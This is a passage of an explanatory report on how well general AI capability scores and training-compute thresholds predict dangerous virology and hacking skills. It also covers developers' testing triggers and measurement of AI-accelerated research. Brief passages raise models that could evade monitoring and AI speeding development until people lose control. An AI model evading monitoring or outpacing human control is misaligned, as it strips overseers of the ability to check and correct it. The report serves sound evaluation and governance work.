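Suppose the correlation of 0.90 comes from models released over several years, but the developer is comparing recent models whose general scores are only a third as spread out. Across all the models, general ability accounted for 0.81 of the variance in virology skill and the residuals for 0.19. A third of the spread means a ninth of the variance, so among the recent models general ability contributes 0.81/9, or 0.09, while the residuals still contribute 0.19. The correlation falls to √(0.09/0.28), or 0.57. A starting correlation of 0.68 would fall to about 0.30.

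As with similar-sized brains, the narrower range lowers the correlation without making the predictions less accurate, so a model predicted to be one original standard deviation below the threshold still has a 1% chance of being over it. But recent models are closer together, with a standard deviation in virology skill of only 0.53 on the original scale, and a model predicted to be one of these smaller standard deviations below the threshold has about an 11% chance of being over it. A developer who measured the distance in the smaller standard deviations but used the old correlation would put the risk at 1%.

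Decisions about testing concern the newest models, which often have similar general scores. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that they agreed less about models close together in the rankings than about randomly chosen ones. The benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

More recent scores show the same problem. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) used 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to predict their scores on GPQA, a test of science questions. The correlation was 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval was ±16 points. The five best models on the software test scored within 1.3 points of one another, but their science scores differed by up to 9.1 points. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, so differences in testing methods may account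 for some of the error.

The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.50 across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 better-known models. A narrower range of general scores would weaken a positive correlation but wouldn't normally make it negative. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes. But the correlation in the subset stayed negative after they allowed for size, so the selection or training of those models probably mattered too.

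### Errors that the correlation doesn't reveal

A new leading model often has a higher general score than any model used to fit the prediction. The main danger is that the old relationship no longer holds for the new model. If it does hold, the higher score adds only a little uncertainty. With 20 past models and a new one 2.5 standard deviations above their average, the typical error grows by about 17%, and the 1% risk becomes about 3%.

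Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. When the new models resembled the old ones, a simple regression had 37% less error than averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods did no better than averaging. Predicting virology skill from a general score should be even harder, because the developer has no answers from the virology test.

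Running a few tests directly on a new model may help predict its other scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released before them. The median error was 9.2 points when the researchers revealed one of the new model's own scores, and 2.6 when they revealed ten. But they counted each revealed score as an error of zero, so some of the drop comes from the added zeros rather than from better predictions.

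Earlier models may also offer no evidence about a new skill. If none of them could do a dangerous task, they all score zero on it, so there is no correlation to calculate. Similarly, the ADeLe Team, which develops scales for rating AI abilities, points out that factor analysis won't find an ability that every model in a sample lacks, because that ability can't explain any of the differences between them.

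Weak elicitation is another source of error. If testers underestimate every model's virology skill by half a standard deviation, the correlation with general scores stays the same. But when a general score predicts that a model is one standard deviation below the threshold, the correct prediction is only half a standard deviation below. With a correlation of 0.90, the model's chance of being dangerous is then 13%, not 1%.

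The computing power a model uses while answering can make this kind of difference. In Amin's data, increasing it raised GPT-5.4's science score by 7.8 points relative to the trend, without further training. That is almost as large as the typical residual of 8.2 points.

All these calculations also assume that the danger threshold's position on the skill scale is known. The threshold depends on real-world harm, and nobody knows exactly what virology score corresponds to a given increase in harm. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that test scores usually put models in roughly the right order but don't reliably measure the distances between them. A model one standard deviation below a threshold could therefore need either a tiny or a large improvement in practical skill to reach it.

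Lewis points out that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, whereas an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs could matter a lot even if it rarely succeeds. Developing software exploits is probably more like making breakthroughs, since an attacker may need only one exploit that works. Reliability probably matters more for producing a virus, because each of a long series of steps must succeed.

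Even if general scores only rank models, a developer could compare a new model with a higher-scoring one that direct tests had found safe. The new model would probably be safe too, but not certainly. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a lower general score than GPT-6.2 Astra but did better on two of four biology tests.

### Ruling a model out through a required skill

A test can be a mediocre predictor overall and still reliably show that weak models lack a dangerous skill. Suppose a model has to understand code before it can exploit a software flaw. In a hypothetical set of models, scores for understanding code are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every model below 50 scores zero at writing exploits, and each model above 50 is equally likely to have any exploit score from 0 to 100.

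The correlation between the two scores is 0.67, almost the same as the correlation that gave a 9% risk. But the developer could skip the exploit test for every model with a code score below 50 without missing a dangerous one. The correlation is modest only because code scores above 50 don't help predict exploit skill.

A low score can therefore rule out that a model is able to carry out an attack, but only under certain conditions. The developer still has to test a high-scoring model directly, because a model that understands code well may lack something else that an attack requires.

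| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The dangerous task requires the skill | A protein-design model can't answer questions in English, but it doesn't need to |
| Nobody else supplies the skill | A human expert, a software tool or another model fills the gap |
| A low score means the model lacks the skill | The model refused, answered in the wrong format or had too little computing time |
| The test covers the level the task requires | The model fails hard questions, but the task needs only easier ones |
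| The model stays the same | Someone trains it further on the missing subject |

Whether a skill is required depends on who is using the model. A model that loses track of long plans probably can't carry out a 32-step cyberattack by itself, but it could still help a hacker with the one step they can't do.

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work best when the attacker can quickly see whether each one has worked, as with many software exploits. They are much less practical when each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

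A test's name also doesn't reliably indicate the skills the test requires, as the bias benchmark BBQ showed. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one.

### Does a profile of abilities do better?

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make these requirements explicit. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover broad branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. ADeLe also rates each model on every scale, at the level where the model answers about half the questions correctly.

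In one of their examples, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's levels add up to 9 and the task's to 5, so comparing totals would suggest the model should succeed. The profile predicts failure because the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2.

To test the method, the researchers gave 15 language models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. An AI model rated the questions. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a program to predict from these ratings whether that model would answer a question correctly. They compared this program with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

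Each score in the table is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Ratings, average | Question text, average | Ratings, OpenAI's o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
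| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The ratings had their clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are the closest equivalent to a new test of a dangerous skill. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate there, with an average error of about four percentage points. But predictive performance fell most for reasoning models such as o1, which were among the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because they had too few very hard questions. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so the problem would probably be worse now.

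The ADeLe Team argues that a single scale such as the ECI predicts less than a profile does. That is plausible, but these results don't test it, because the team compared the ratings with the question text, not with a general index. Zhu compared one index with several factors and found that using several gave only a small improvement. A profile may not need all 18 scales, since Zhou and colleagues got similar results with six.

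The method also isn't ready to rule out dangerous skills in a model. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the method's co-authors, recommends using it alongside tests of particular subjects and notes that it doesn't yet cover planning and carrying out long tasks. The method's knowledge scales are also broad, so extra training on virology might barely change a model's profile. Researchers could check this by rating the questions in a virology test, predicting how models with different amounts of virology training would score, and then giving those models the test.

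## How are general measures used to decide when a model is tested?

Regulators and developers mostly use general measures to decide which models need testing for dangerous skills and when, rather than as a substitute for the tests. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors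 such as its benchmark results or number of users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. In both states, the heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

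Neither state requires a particular test of virology or hacking skill. Large developers must instead publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, so they decide most of the details, including what prompts a test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

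### Strong models below the line

Kaplan revealed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A colleague clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). By that count, most of the year's Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

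The strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions to this "most". Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, says in a reply to backslashN that they may well have used more than 10^26.

The colleague was Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports his view that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss strong models when used alone. He thinks the threshold left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient.

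Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that proposal in an essay calling for mandatory testing. According to 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), he proposed thresholds for AI revenue ($500 million) and AI research spending ($1 billion) alongside the compute threshold, and wanted governments to be able to block a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27 FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his earlier warning that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".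 Kaplan's figures, published a few days after Sacks's latest remarks, weaken his argument about leading models, since some of them evidently needed less than a tenth of the compute he cites. His concern about small companies is partly separate, and revenue thresholds would address it more directly than a higher compute threshold.

Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 10^25 in just over two years. The new threshold would then have the same problem as the old one.

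### Triggers in developers' frameworks

Most leading developers have published frameworks for testing their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes them as guidelines for how and when a developer will assess its models, and how the results affect decisions about training or release. Early frameworks often gave numbers.

| Framework | When the developer planned to test |
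|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a 4-fold rise in effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation |

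Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for improvements in method. If a developer doubles the compute and uses a method that gets twice as much from each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. This partly solves the problem shown by Kaplan's figures, because a more efficient model no longer looks weaker than it is. But the developer has to estimate how much its methods have improved, usually from a general measure such as pre-training loss, and an outsider can't easily check the estimate.

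Developers can improve a finished model with better tools, prompts or further training. Triggers based on elapsed time therefore require them to test the model again after a set period, even if no general measure has changed.

Later frameworks rely more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its danger thresholds, unless existing safeguards already address the risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the fixed multiples with regular tests of its most powerful models and tests of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires a risk report every three to six months.

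These rules are more flexible and harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and companies weakened some commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. The study scored what companies had written down, so a company could be testing more carefully than its score suggests.

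### General benchmarks as triggers

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, used a general coding benchmark in its July 2024 policy. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, Magic would begin a full set of dangerous capability evaluations. If those evaluations weren't ready, it would halt development until they were.

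The rule was easy to understand and apply, but its threshold was soon out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about 66%, so anyone could now download a model above the level that was supposed to warn of a new danger. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding problems, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the same thing from one year to the next. Magic doesn't seem to have announced that any of its own models reached the threshold, so the rule may never have been tested publicly.

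Microsoft's February 2025 framework uses a broader set of general tests, covering general, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long documents, spatial understanding, planning with tools, and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones, and if a model does well enough on them, it tests the dangerous skills themselves in more detail. This method is similar to ruling out a model because it lacks a required skill, and it works under the same conditions. It should work well for a general model that might carry out cyberattacks, but Microsoft would learn little from it about a protein-design model.

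### Exemptions for similar models

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, didn't meet either of the policy's criteria when compared with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have skipped the assessment but ran tests anyway.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a more detailed exemption. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. They don't have to if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to the risk in question. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment already, or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it was built and how it behaves. The new model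 then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer can foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible or minor differences.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The word "all" makes this much stricter than comparing general scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results on SecureBio's biology tests might average out to no change, but under the Code, OpenAI would have to argue that the increases were too minor to matter. The exemption also applies only to outside evaluation, so the developer still has to assess the risk itself.

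Its weak point is the choice of benchmarks. Two models could get the same scores on multiple-choice exams even if one is much better at diagnosing a failed experiment. The third condition should catch this, but only if the developer already knows about the difference.

Under the Code, signatories should also choose trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, or the computing power the model uses to answer. The last of these matters because, in AISI's cyber results, a larger token budget raised some models' time horizons sevenfold without further training.

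### The case for and against general triggers

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to quantify, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it from chips and bills. A developer also can't lower it by training a model to do badly on a test. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer attention, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

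Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be useful. The Claude figures support her objection to fixed thresholds. They are weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, provided regulators keep lowering the threshold and have another way to catch the models below it.

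No adjustment to the compute threshold would catch a narrow skill that takes little compute to add. In the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, further training restored much of the missing biology knowledge but added only about 0.06% to the total compute. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in compute would need a rise of 300%.

Pre-training loss has a related weakness. Pachocki proposed that each company commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and some of his company's data illustrate them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index.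 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A safety team watching only the loss would have seen no reason to retest 3.7 Sonnet and would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

The comparisons are imperfect because the companies measure loss on different text and the index scores came from different test settings. Kaplan also worries that if companies agreed to limit only pre-training, they might do more reinforcement learning instead, which could bring its own safety problems. Anthropic proposes considering together what the finished model can do, whether it could evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI is doing.

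A general index of finished models avoids the problem with loss, because it includes gains from every stage of training. But it is only available after the developer has built the model, and it can still miss a narrow skill. The index may be acceptable for deciding when to start a test, since a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary test. Using it to skip a test is riskier, because even a strong correlation leaves some chance of missing a dangerous model.

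### When the general trend is itself the evidence

General measures are especially relevant to one dangerous skill, AI research ability. One of the main fears about it is that AI will speed up AI development until people can't keep control of it. If that is happening, models should be improving faster in general, so the general trend is fairly direct evidence of the harm rather than a stand-in for some other test.

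Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to look for this. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the research group, says that this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and that its scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fits one line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of later models, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 15 points a year before some date and 30 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

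A higher ratio doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top public score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. A new training method can therefore make scores rise faster even if AI does none of the research. Anthropic credited human researchers for the faster rise in its own index before Mythos Preview.

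METR has twice questioned how Anthropic weighed such evidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and said the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

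In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its risk report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

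To examine the pace of progress directly, METR staff then worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the estimate.

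| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same, across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes recent slopes harder to measure.

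METR had to look beyond the index to find the cause of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

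Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public slope estimates are consistent with both METR's conclusion and a much smaller speed-up.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. This is a sensible way to use the rate of progress, because an acceleration shows up in that rate only after several models have already improved faster than expected.

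Anthropic has also begun to measure AI's contribution more directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but unlike the slope of an index, it measures who is doing the work.
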